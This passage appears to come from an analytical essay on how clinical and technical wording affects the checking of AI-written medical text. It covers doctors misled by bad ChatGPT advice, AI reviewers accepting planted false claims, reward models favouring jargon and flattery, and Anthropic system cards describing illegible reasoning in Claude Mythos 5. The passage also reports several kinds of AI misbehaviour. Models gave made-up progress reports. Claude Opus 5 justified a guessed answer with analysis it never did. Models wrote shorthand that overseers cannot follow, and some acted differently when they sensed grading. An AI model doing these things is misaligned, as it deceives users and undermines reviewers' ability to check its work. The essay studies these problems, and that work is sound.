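These averages cover all six cases, so if the doctors did equally well on the three with sound advice, the reasoning score on the other three fell by about 28 points. Training did not protect them from bad advice, although the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

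The researchers attribute the drop to automation bias, but the trial compared bad advice with good advice, not with no advice. Good advice may have raised scores above what the doctors could have managed alone, in which case the drop includes the loss of that help as well as the harm from errors. Some doctors probably did accept wrong advice, but the trial can't show how many would have reached the right diagnosis without it.

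NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group of the trial consulted ChatGPT. It introduces the trial by asking how vulnerable doctors are to a "fluency trap", but the trial can't measure that because the researchers varied whether the advice was correct, not how fluent it was.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a possible remedy in a second trial. In it, 72 doctors trained to use AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also received a prompt to scrutinise the advice. They first saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, which was meant to keep them from expecting too much. With each case, they then saw an accuracy rating for the recommendation and a coloured traffic light, both based on the average judgement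 of three other language models.

The doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), though the benefit could be small. A red light marks which recommendation to doubt, so the warnings did more than encourage general caution. If the ratings were accurate, they should have improved the doctors' sensitivity (d') rather than just making them readier to object. But the trial combined the general warning with the case-by-case ratings, so we can't tell which of them helped. The approach also depends on the other models, and AI reviewers can miss false advice in discharge notes.

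### The "basilar ganglia"

In May 2024 Google researchers published *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*, a paper about the company's Med-Gemini models. The paper includes a report that a model wrote from a CT scan of a patient's head. The report mentions an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" (an infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood), but the brain has no "basilar ganglia". The basal ganglia are clusters of nerve cells deep in the brain that help to control movement, and the basilar artery supplies the brainstem.

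The paper's caption labels the example as correct. The paper has more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication, but none of them caught the error, according to The Verge. Google repeated the error in a blog post. Bryan Moore, a neurologist who also researches AI, noticed it and contacted the company. Google changed "basilar" to "basal" in the post without saying so, and its employees told Moore that "basilar" was a typo.

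After Moore criticised the silent edit in public, Google restored the original wording and added an explanation. The post, *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024), now describes "basilar" as "a common mis-transcription of 'basal'" that the model learned from its training data. It adds that the meaning of the report is unchanged. The paper still contained the error when The Verge published its article in August 2025.

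Google's explanation is plausible, since the two words sound alike and radiologists often dictate their reports, though Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought the error was more likely a hallucination than a typo. If Google is right, people had let the same error through in ordinary reports before any AI repeated it. The error could still cause harm. Shah called it "super dangerous", and The Verge points out that doctors typically treat a problem in the basal ganglia very differently from one in the basilar artery.

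The reviewers may have read "basilar" as "basal" because they knew what the phrase should be, much as people overlook Moses in the question about the ark. Reviewers from other fields may instead have assumed that the structure existed, as a biologist might with "vegetative electron microscopy". Nobody has established which of these happened, and Google did not directly answer when The Verge asked why the error got through.

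Readers are also likely to skim the rest of the report, which rules out bleeding four times in slightly different words. The sentence after the "basilar ganglia infarct" says that no infarction is visible. A radiologist might take that to mean only that there is no fresh damage, but a careful reader would at least have questioned it. A plain version, such as "an old stroke deep in the left side of the brain", would have avoided the false term but lost the precise location, which a neurologist needs.

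The same paper contains evidence that specialists can find errors in this kind of language. A radiologist with access to the scans compared 92 AI reports on head and neck scans with the original reports and judged only 17% of the AI reports to be as good or better. About half of the AI reports with the most serious faults omitted something, and the other half included something invented, such as a cyst. This radiologist was grading the reports, whereas the "basilar ganglia" example was chosen to illustrate what the model could do.

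### Errors in notes from clinic visits

AI "scribes" listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts for errors. They found omissions in 18% of these drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and details from the visit that the AI wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. In one draft, the AI added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. In another, it recommended a higher dose if the symptoms improved.

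Most of the errors were mild or moderate, but 19 drafts (5.3%) contained one that the doctor thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. If the 356 drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 had such an error. This may be too low, because it counts only the errors that doctors noticed. Those doctors had been at the visit and usually assessed the draft within a day. A colleague who reads the note months later has no memory of the visit, so she would have little chance of noticing that the AI left out a symptom.

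Doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in the 960 notes for which the software company supplied figures, and they left 14.9% of these notes untouched. Such light editing isn't necessarily careless, since the doctors had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed, which probably reflects differences in taste as well as care. The percentage doesn't show whether a doctor corrected an error or only reworded a sentence.

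### Drafts that clinicians reject or rewrite

Doctors leave many AI drafts unused and edit others. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare workers at a large New York health system for about 10 months and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. Better prompts had raised the rate from 12% to 20%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in real-world pilots elsewhere and a near-universal need for edits.

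These figures make it less likely that AI errors regularly reach patients without a clinician reading them, but they don't show that clinicians are good at finding errors. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, and staff preferred concise drafts. Staff may have ignored many drafts for being too long or unnecessary. The people who do use a draft may also be those who trust it most.

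In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital reviewed 292 pairs of summaries without knowing whether a physician or an AI had written each one. Both reviewers fully trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries but only 85.3% of the AI's, although they rated the two kinds about equally correct. This counts against the idea that clinicians are easily taken in by AI prose in a clinical register.

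*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors copied a chatbot's assessments into their own notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that the doctors did not adopt the AI's text directly. It is weaker evidence that they would reject a wrong assessment, because the two groups' notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly agreed with what the doctors already thought.

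Correcting a draft can also take a lot of work. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written. Another language model matched the sentences of each reply with the draft and estimated what a clinician would have to add or delete, so the study did not observe actual editing. In a test with 300 real patient messages, three small models without special training covered only 26% of the content that the clinicians wanted, and 7% of what the models wrote matched the clinicians' replies.

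A mismatch isn't always an error, since two good doctors may answer the same message differently. Still, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that the researchers concluded editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that doctors would need to edit less than 30% of a draft to benefit substantially. The team has yet to measure how long editing takes. If it is slow, a busy doctor has a reason to send a mediocre draft unedited, whatever its register.

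Dartmouth describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and worried about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. The clinicians in this study wrote their replies without starting from the AI's drafts. A doctor who started from the advice about diet might not have thought of pregnancy, just as most doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation did not think of ketoacidosis. Hospitals could test this by asking some doctors to write down the most important point of their reply before they see the draft.

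## How AI reviewers respond to clinical and technical wording

The traffic-light warnings to doctors about ChatGPT's advice came from three other language models. AI systems now do much of this checking because people's time is expensive. If an AI reviewer is more likely to accept a claim that sounds clinical, a wrong dose could get past both the model that drafted it and the model that checked it. AI systems also score answers during training, and a scorer that gives jargon higher scores could train other models to use it.

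### One false recommendation in a discharge note

In 2026 Omar and colleagues published a large test of AI reviewers in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that they gave 20 language models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical claims. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the lead researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, mentions only nine models and over a million prompts, but several other reports give the larger figures.

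Two physicians took real discharge notes from a US hospital and added one invented recommendation to each. One altered note told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". Physicians also picked 140 health myths from Reddit posts and wrote 300 short clinical scenarios.

Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that, when the question was neutral, the models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes and 8.9% of those from Reddit. They also accepted few of the false claims in the doctors' scenarios. The overall rate was about 32%, but it depends on the mix of documents, so the discharge-note rate is more relevant to a hospital that uses AI to check clinical notes.

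The researchers then added faulty arguments to the claims. A senior clinician's endorsement raised the overall acceptance rate to 35%, and a warning about the consequences of ignoring the advice raised it to 34%, according to Science-Based Medicine. Most of the other arguments made the models less likely to accept the claims. For example, when a prompt described a claim as popular, acceptance fell to about one in eight.

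Three percentage points is a small effect, and the wording of the question may explain some of it. In the examples that Science-Based Medicine quotes, the neutral prompt asked whether the recommendation contained "any medically incorrect information", while the authority prompt asked whether the model considered it "medically correct". A model that tends to answer yes would flag more claims under the neutral prompt and accept more under the authority prompt.

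The models differed far more from one another. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Gemma-3-4B-it, a much smaller model, accepted up to 64%. Models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every question.

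Every document in the study contained a false claim, so the acceptance rates can't show whether a model recognised the false claims in Reddit posts or distrusted all Reddit posts.

### Cold milk and garlic

Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concludes that what matters to these models is less "whether a claim is correct than how it is written". Comparing the discharge notes with the Reddit posts can't support this, because they contained different claims. Dennstädt and Science-Based Medicine both describe the two sources as containing the same or similar false information, but the physicians invented the recommendations in the notes and took the myths from real posts.

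One of the Reddit myths involved rectal garlic. The models' training data probably included many debunkings of such rumours, whereas nobody had debunked a recommendation that a physician had just made up. The invented advice was also fairly plausible. Another note told the patient to dissolve a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients, and a reviewer might miss that error in any register.

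The doctors' scenarios are also evidence against explaining the results by style alone. The researchers designed them to be realistic and clinically relevant, yet the models accepted few of the false claims in them. If a clinical setting were enough to mislead the models, they should have accepted closer to 46%. However, the scenarios may have been plainer than real notes, or their errors more obvious. A fairer test would put the cold milk advice in a Reddit post and the garlic claim in a discharge note.

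### The same wrong diagnosis from a doctor or a layperson

*ROUNDS* (November 2026) compares sources more cleanly. Models received all the evidence in a clinical case, followed by a wrong diagnosis from either a clinician or a layperson. Every model did worse on every dataset when the suggestion came from a clinician. On the dataset with the largest gap, average accuracy was 34.1% after a clinician's suggestion and 61.0% after a layperson's.

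In a further test, the researchers changed only the stated source of the advice, not its wording. Advice attributed to a clinician still did more harm. Some of the difference between discharge notes and Reddit posts could therefore come from the models recognising a hospital document, regardless of its wording.

These models already had the evidence and had often reached the right answer, although deferring to a doctor is often sensible. When GPT-5 mini changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after a clinician advised it, its new answer matched the clinician's suggestion 87.9% of the time.

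*Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) tested 11 model configurations on medical questions they could otherwise answer correctly. In one of its two categories of misleading context, false claims attributed to an authority misled the models 69.5% of the time on average, compared with 65.2% for neutral claims and 18.5% for claims attributed to patients. With medium reasoning, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted authority claims about eight points better than neutral ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted them less well than neutral ones.

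On these figures, the models seem to discount patients' claims more than they defer to experts. If so, plain or personal wording might help an AI reviewer catch a false claim, but it could also lead it to reject a true one. The paper calculated the rate for each framing from the claims that used it, so differences in the claims' content may again have contributed.

Models can also address a false assumption in a question and still provide the information requested. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tested models on 100 patient questions based on false assumptions. GPT-5 addressed a false assumption in 88 of its answers but provided the requested information in 73, so at least 61 answers did both. An organisation that counts only how often its AI reviewer mentions an error could miss this problem.

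### The same facts in six registers

Most studies of sources do not examine register. Xia (2026) varied it in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, using 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital. Each case appeared in six registers, including anxious, dialectal and precise technical ones, in both Chinese and English. For the five strongest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, diagnostic accuracy varied by less than three percentage points across the registers. Astra's accuracy ranged from 97.9% to 99.1% in Chinese.

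This is good evidence that the leading models can extract the same facts from very different wording. But the cases were common and typical, so the models got nearly all of them right, which left little room for register to affect the results. The study also had no planted errors, and a model that reads true facts well in any register may still accept false ones too readily.

Xia also found that an automatic check can mistake a change of wording for a loss of content. When the patient used simple language, the models often repeated the patient's own phrase, such as "a heavy pressure in the chest". The check counted keywords such as "retrosternal crushing pain", so it marked more facts as dropped when the patient spoke simply. A crude AI reviewer could make the same mistake and penalise a plain-language draft for omitting facts that it contains.

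*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found a larger effect. Twelve open clinical models lost about ten points of accuracy when researchers retold cases in a patient's voice, and larger models were no less affected. Having a model first turn the patient's account back into a clinical vignette halved the loss, but the rewritten vignettes often contained invented details. It isn't clear why the two studies' results differ. Weaker models may depend more on clinical wording, but the accuracy of Xia's three weakest models also varied by less than four points in Chinese.

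Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, came closer to the ideal experiment. They paired each of 500 medical exam questions with a right and a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair four times, as textbook prose, a patient's words, a clinical note and casual internet chat.

The researchers asked four small open models whether each answer was correct. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict whether an answer was correct from the models' internal activity, rather than rely on the models' replies. They measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

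The probe was trained on textbook prose, and its AUROC fell by about 0.10 on average in the other three registers, with the largest drop in clinical notes. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold for flagging, so the drop reflects a loss of sensitivity rather than a tendency to flag less often. But some of the loss must come from testing the probe on styles it had never seen. Switching to questions from a different exam lowered AUROC by 0.21, about twice as much as changing the register. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the result may not apply to the much larger models that companies now use.

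### Correct terms flagged and missing facts overlooked

Clinical wording can also lead an AI reviewer to flag accurate statements as errors. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), the company Augnito had an AI reviewer compare notes with transcripts of 100 consultations and flag anything that nobody had explicitly said. It classed 35.2% of the notes' claims as hallucinations, compared with 10.4% for human annotators. One patient had nausea but no vomiting, and the reviewer rejected "nausea without emesis" because the word "emesis" was not in the transcript. It also rejected "lisinopril" because the patient had called the drug by its brand name, Zestril.

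New instructions to accept medical synonyms and reasonable inferences, together with a medical reference database, cut the rate to 9.1%. This is similar to the human rate, but the AI reviewer and the annotators may have flagged different claims. The new instructions also seem to have been too lenient. In Augnito's own example, the reviewer accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript doesn't mention any vital signs.

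The note in this example also says the patient has a "15 pack-year history" of smoking, which means the equivalent of a pack a day for 15 years. He had said only that he smoked for about 15 years. The paper lists two errors for this patient, and neither is the pack-year figure. The clinical term makes a guess about how much he smoked look like a measurement, and a reviewer who accepts such terms as paraphrases could easily miss it.

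AI reviewers also miss errors for reasons unrelated to wording. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error and tested how often AI reviewers scored the flawed note below the clean one. Guessing would give 50%. Eight versions of the reviewer scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

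Rewording the instructions did not make the reviewers usefully better at finding omissions. It helped more to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One method based on this idea flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean ones. Another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Their sensitivity was almost the same:

d' = z(0.246) − z(0.027) ≈ 1.24

d' = z(0.369) − z(0.062) ≈ 1.20

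The method that caught more omissions therefore did so by flagging more notes, not by better distinguishing flawed notes from sound ones. Fox and colleagues cite a study with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so the difficulty with omissions may be particular to AI reviewers. They could miss an omission such as an unlisted allergy whatever the note's register.

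### How reward models judge jargon

A reward model scores an answer to a question. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, then use its scores to train a chatbot. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how four reward models responded to jargon, length, lists, flattery and vagueness. It also tested three general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) as evaluators by asking them to choose the better of two answers.

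To measure the effect of jargon, the researchers needed pairs of answers that differed in little else. GPT-4o answered a question that a real user had asked a chatbot, rewrote the answer with technical terms, and then rewrote that version in simple language. The researchers compared only the two rewrites.

This method comes from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), which reports that a model asked to change one feature of a text usually changes others too, for example by correcting typos. Suppose an answer scores 3.0, tidying it adds 0.5, and jargon takes off 0.2. The jargon version, which has also been tidied, scores 3.3, and the simple rewrite scores 3.5. Comparing the jargon version with the original would suggest that jargon adds 0.3, whereas comparing it with the simple rewrite gives the correct effect, −0.2, because both versions have been tidied.

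The side effects cancel out only if they are the same in both directions, which is doubtful for jargon. GPT-4o may add detail when it writes for specialists and leave detail out when it writes for the public. In the paper's example, a remark about exercise and body weight becomes one about "adipocyte lipolysis", the breakdown of fat in fat cells, which the plain answer doesn't mention. GPT-4o was instructed to change nothing else when it changed the length, but not when it changed the jargon.

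Three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers calculated two measures:

skew = pairs where the model prefers the jargon version ÷ all pairs

miscalibration = pairs where the model disagrees with the human majority ÷ all pairs

The reward models preferred the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs, while the human majority preferred it in only 20.9%. The models therefore had no overall preference for jargon, but they did not share people's dislike of it. They disagreed with the majority in more than half of the pairs. If their choices had been completely unrelated to people's, the expected disagreement would have been

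0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 ≈ 0.49

The models were no better than chance at predicting which version of an answer people would prefer, but people often disagreed with each other as well. The paper's agreement rate of 77.3% implies that all three judges agreed on only about a third of the pairs that had a clear majority. The difference in skew is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the verdict for any one pair.

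The AI evaluators' preferences differed most from people's on length and vagueness. The evaluators also chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half for people. Favoring vague answers may be a worse fault in a reviewer than favoring jargon, because readers can look up a term like "adipocyte lipolysis".

### How a small lean could become a habit

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Reward models usually assume that the probability of choosing one answer over another depends on the difference between their scores. If jargon were the only difference, a model would match the annotators by giving it a bonus of

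b = ln(0.544 ÷ 0.456) ≈ 0.18

This bonus is small, but a chatbot in training learns to get higher scores rather than to match the annotators' percentages. If two answers are otherwise equal, the one with jargon always scores higher.

Developers usually limit this effect with a penalty, often of strength β, for departing too far from the original chatbot. If training reaches its optimum and jargon is unrelated to an answer's other merits, the odds that an answer contains jargon are multiplied by e^(b/β). The table shows the results for an imaginary chatbot that used jargon in 20% of its answers before training.

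| Penalty (β) | Factor by which the odds rise | Answers with jargon after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 59% |
| 0.05 | 34 | 89% |

With a weak penalty, a preference barely visible in the data could produce a chatbot that uses jargon most of the time. Real training is messier and often stops well short of the optimum. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a chatbot, so they haven't shown that this happens. Their reward models also chose jargon in slightly less than half of the controlled pairs, which doesn't fit a simple bonus for jargon.

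Annotators chose jargon 54.4% of the time, but chance could plausibly explain that if fewer than about 500 of the 2,500 pairs had jargon in only one answer. Even a real preference for those answers wouldn't prove that annotators liked jargon, since the answers with technical terms may have been more accurate or detailed. That could be why people chose jargon much less often in the controlled pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another reason, that jargon was easier to notice in those pairs. A reward model trained on the original choices could still learn to reward jargon instead of accuracy, especially as annotators miss many errors in confident answers.

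### Teaching reward models to avoid jargon

To correct the models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer contained jargon. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer with technical terms, and the reward model learned to prefer the answer without them. The researchers used 750 of these counterexamples and 250 ordinary pairs for jargon, and did much the same for the other four features. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

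| Feature | Skew | Miscalibration (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, almost entirely because it fell for vagueness and jargon. The changes for the other three features could be due to chance. The models' scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

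After the repair, the reward models chose the answer with jargon in about 22% of pairs, almost as rarely as people did. But they still disagreed with the human majority in at least a third of pairs. If their choices had been unrelated to people's, they would have disagreed in about 34% of pairs at these rates. The models seem to have learned to avoid jargon in general but not to recognize when people want it, as might be expected from counterexamples in which the jargon was always in the worse answer.

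*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested AI evaluators and newer reward models for 12 biases, including a bias towards authority, and found that even strong models remained highly susceptible to several.

Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't plant errors in the pairs they used in their experiments, so we don't know whether reward models miss more false statements when they are written in jargon, or whether the repair would help the models find them. The repair might make some errors harder to find if it taught a chatbot to write "blood thinner" instead of "apixaban".

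## Claude Mythos 5 and working text that became harder to read

A reward model that favours jargon could train a chatbot to use more technical terms, but a model can also invent its own terms. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in 2026 this working text became harder to read in several of Anthropic's models.

In June Anthropic published a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is available to the public. Mythos 5's reasoning text was "somewhat denser" than earlier models' and contained more jargon. It often read like a telegram, and a few passages were almost completely illegible.

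Users don't see this text in full. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, says that Fable 5 gives its users only summaries of it. Researchers, outside testers and AI monitors check the full text for mistakes and misconduct. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists reading a model's reasoning among the methods developers now rely on, but warns that future models may not reason in text at all.

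### A private language for a card puzzle

To see how Mythos 5 behaved in training, Anthropic had older Claude models summarise several hundred thousand transcripts, and researchers reviewed the summaries. The transcripts came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. In a few kinds of task, Mythos 5's reasoning became illegible when the model worked for a long time.

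The worst case was a card puzzle. In most of its long attempts near the end of training, the model started in ordinary language and then drifted into text such as "9♥-celled-at-t1-dig".

A patient reader can decode some of this. The puzzle seems to resemble FreeCell, a solitaire game in which the player parks cards in spare cells while digging through columns. The fragment probably means that the nine of hearts goes into a cell while the model digs through column 1. "Chunk-cap" may be the number of cards the model can move at once. The model gives it as 1 when the cells are full, which fits the FreeCell rule that a player can move one more card than there are empty cells. Skull emojis seem to mark dead ends, and the text includes German profanity at one point.

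This looks like a real technical register, with terms that have fairly stable meanings, but only the model uses them. A reader can't look up "chunk-cap" the way a nurse can look up an unfamiliar abbreviation like "NVAF". If the model had miscounted its empty cells, a reviewer would have little chance of finding the mistake, even though it would be on the page.

The model typically returned to a more normal register shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person. Anthropic also describes the puzzle as an extreme example, and other samples in the card read more like a busy colleague's notes. In a test involving the blood thinner warfarin, the model wrote "50mg OD = 10x normal dose". A pharmacist could follow that easily, although ISMP would object to "OD". In another sample, a Chinese word meaning roughly "prove" appears in the middle of an English sentence.

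### How Anthropic measured legibility

The main measurement comes from an automated audit of about 2,900 sessions. In each session, one AI model tested Mythos 5 in simulated situations, from routine requests to attempted misuse. Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, then scored the transcript on several dozen qualities. One was "illegible thinking", which Anthropic defines as "un-human-like" thinking text that is difficult to follow. Mythos 5 scored clearly worse on it than Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6.

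The comparison is useful because the models faced the same scenarios. But an AI judge from the same family might understand shorthand that a person couldn't, or mark down odd-looking text that a person could work out. The definition also combines strangeness with difficulty, and a text can have either without the other. The audit didn't test whether people could find errors in the reasoning, so the score doesn't show how many they would miss.

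A second test, from Guan and colleagues, gave a more reassuring result. It used maths and physics questions with only a few known routes to the answer. For each correct answer, an AI judge looked for one of those routes in the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 did about as well as other Claude models, so its denser text still tended to include the essential step. However, a judge who knows which theorem to look for has an easier job than a reviewer following an unfamiliar argument. The test also used exam questions, while the worst text came from much longer tasks.

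### The part that users read

Users can find the same problem in the replies. People who tried Mythos 5 before its release reported "dense, difficult-to-follow writing in places" and said it explained less of its ongoing work unprompted. Anthropic notes that none of this feedback was entirely new. Its audit scored illegible thinking but not illegible replies, so we have complaints about the replies but no measurement of the problem.

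According to the Anthropic guide, Fable 5 can write in chains of arrows, go too deep into implementation or use overly technical phrasing in long sessions with many tool calls. It can also refer to thinking the user never saw, which may be the worst fault for a reviewer because she can't look that thinking up in any reference work.

Suppose a model spends the night changing a hospital's prescription software and reports, "apix freq → path B → green, guard kept". A pharmacist can't tell from this what path B was or what the guard does. A clear report would be "The software now warns staff who prescribe apixaban once a day, but it doesn't stop them. Please decide whether it should." The shorthand leaves out that decision, and a hurried reader might take "green" to mean that everything is fine.

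The guide suggests instructions that developers can add to the model's prompt. Under these instructions, the model may use shorthand between tool calls but should write its final message for someone who has seen none of the work. The message should open with the outcome, followed by the one or two things the model needs from the reader, "each explained as if new". The model should write complete sentences, spell out terms, and explain in plain language any file or other identifier it mentions. It should avoid arrow chains, stacks of hyphenated words and labels it made up while working. It should choose clarity over brevity when it can't achieve both.

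Another instruction in the guide is to shorten a report by dropping details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, rather than squeezing the same details into fragments. This is sensible for review too, because a reviewer can check three full sentences more easily than ten compressed facts. But the model may drop a detail the reviewer needed, and omissions are hard to notice.

Anthropic writes that the readability instructions mitigate the problem but gives no figures. It does report that a separate instruction, to check each progress claim against a tool result, nearly eliminated made-up status reports in its tests. A developer would want both instructions, since a clearly written report can still be false. The guide also advises against telling the model to reproduce its reasoning in a reply, because this can trigger a refusal. A reviewer puzzled by a reference to earlier thinking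 may therefore have to ask for a fresh explanation.

### Whether later models wrote more clearly

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports more illegible thinking than in Opus 4.8. *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sonnet 5's illegibility score had also risen somewhat, though the text was mostly dense or repetitive, with an occasional word in the wrong language. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. The table combines the comparisons in the three cards.

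| Model | Less legible than | More legible than |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 | None of the models compared |
| Opus 5 (July) | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Mythos 5.1 |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Opus 5 (slightly) | Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 |

Legibility therefore improved after June, but by September it had probably not returned to the level of Opus 4.8. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is uncertain because it combines results from two audits, and Anthropic changed the scenarios between June and July. Anthropic also acknowledges that its audit has relatively limited coverage of very long tasks. Mythos 5's text was worst on those tasks, so the improvement may not extend to them.

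Complaints about the replies changed too. Early users of Opus 5 mainly mentioned overconfident claims, over-dramatic phrasing and "glitchy" passages, which often switched language temporarily. Anthropic does not list dense writing among the main themes.

The Opus 5 card also has a good example of why readable working text is valuable. The model was given a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its reasoning, it called this a classic problem, guessed that the answer was "commonly B" and settled on B without a clear view of the pattern. In its reply, it said that only one option kept the diagonals consistent where the faces meet. Anthropic points out that the model never did this analysis.

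The reply gives a geometric reason in the right vocabulary, so a reviewer who saw only the reply would have to solve the puzzle herself to check it. If she also had the reasoning, she could see within seconds that the model had guessed. She might not have noticed the guess if it had been written in the shorthand of the card puzzle.

Legible text can still be dishonest. Anthropic separately scores "unfaithful thinking", which is reasoning that would surprise someone who had read only the reply. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on this score and worse on legibility.

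### Why the text might become harder to read

The June card doesn't settle on a cause. It includes Mythos Preview's review of a draft, written with access to many of Anthropic's internal discussions. The review lists legibility among the model's regressions and adds that the company had expected some regressions as likely side effects of decisions to improve the model in other ways, but it doesn't specify which ones. Anthropic considered the review broadly reasonable.

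One possible cause is that training compresses the text. If only the final answer earns a reward, nothing in training keeps the reasoning readable, and any shorthand that helps the model solve problems can spread. The card puzzle partly fits this explanation, since the shorthand appeared near the end of training. But the sample is not very concise, as it repeats itself and includes many skulls and a long scream. The lack of pressure to write readably seems to have mattered more than any pressure to write briefly.

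Technical errors also caused the reasoning text itself to be graded in a small fraction of training episodes. This probably doesn't explain the change, because Anthropic reports that similar errors affected some earlier models. Grading the reasoning could also just as easily have made it clearer.

The shorthand may instead be a habit that forms within a single task. A model rereads its own text as it writes, so it can reuse the labels it coins and build new abbreviations on old ones. This would explain why the puzzle attempts began in normal English, and why the guide associates unclear replies with long sessions. Researchers could test the idea by interrupting an attempt halfway, replacing the model's notes with a plain summary and letting the model continue. If the shorthand came from habit, it should take a while to return. If it came back at once, the difficulty of the later moves would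 be a better explanation. Training could still contribute by strengthening the habit.

The model may also fail to account for what its reader knows. Its references to thinking the user never saw are fairly direct evidence of this. But Mythos 5 usually dropped its shorthand before replying, so it must have accounted for the reader to some extent.

A related experiment suggests that the model's prose depends on who it expects to read it. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of awareness that its coding work was being graded, the model's replies contained fewer declarations that it had followed instructions, fewer remarks about its own good conduct and fewer minor decisions flagged as judgement calls. Rewriting the tasks to look more like real use had a similar effect. The experiment didn't measure jargon, but a grader often has the whole task in view, so a model that learns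 to write for graders may explain too little to a user returning after a break.

### Training a model so that others can check it

OpenAI researchers tried to train for legibility directly in 2024. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues had a strong model, the prover, write solutions to school-level maths problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judge whether they were correct. They sometimes rewarded the prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and sometimes for wrong ones that fooled it. They then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process. The verifier became harder to fool, and the prover, when rewarded for correct solutions, had to write ones that a weaker reader could follow.

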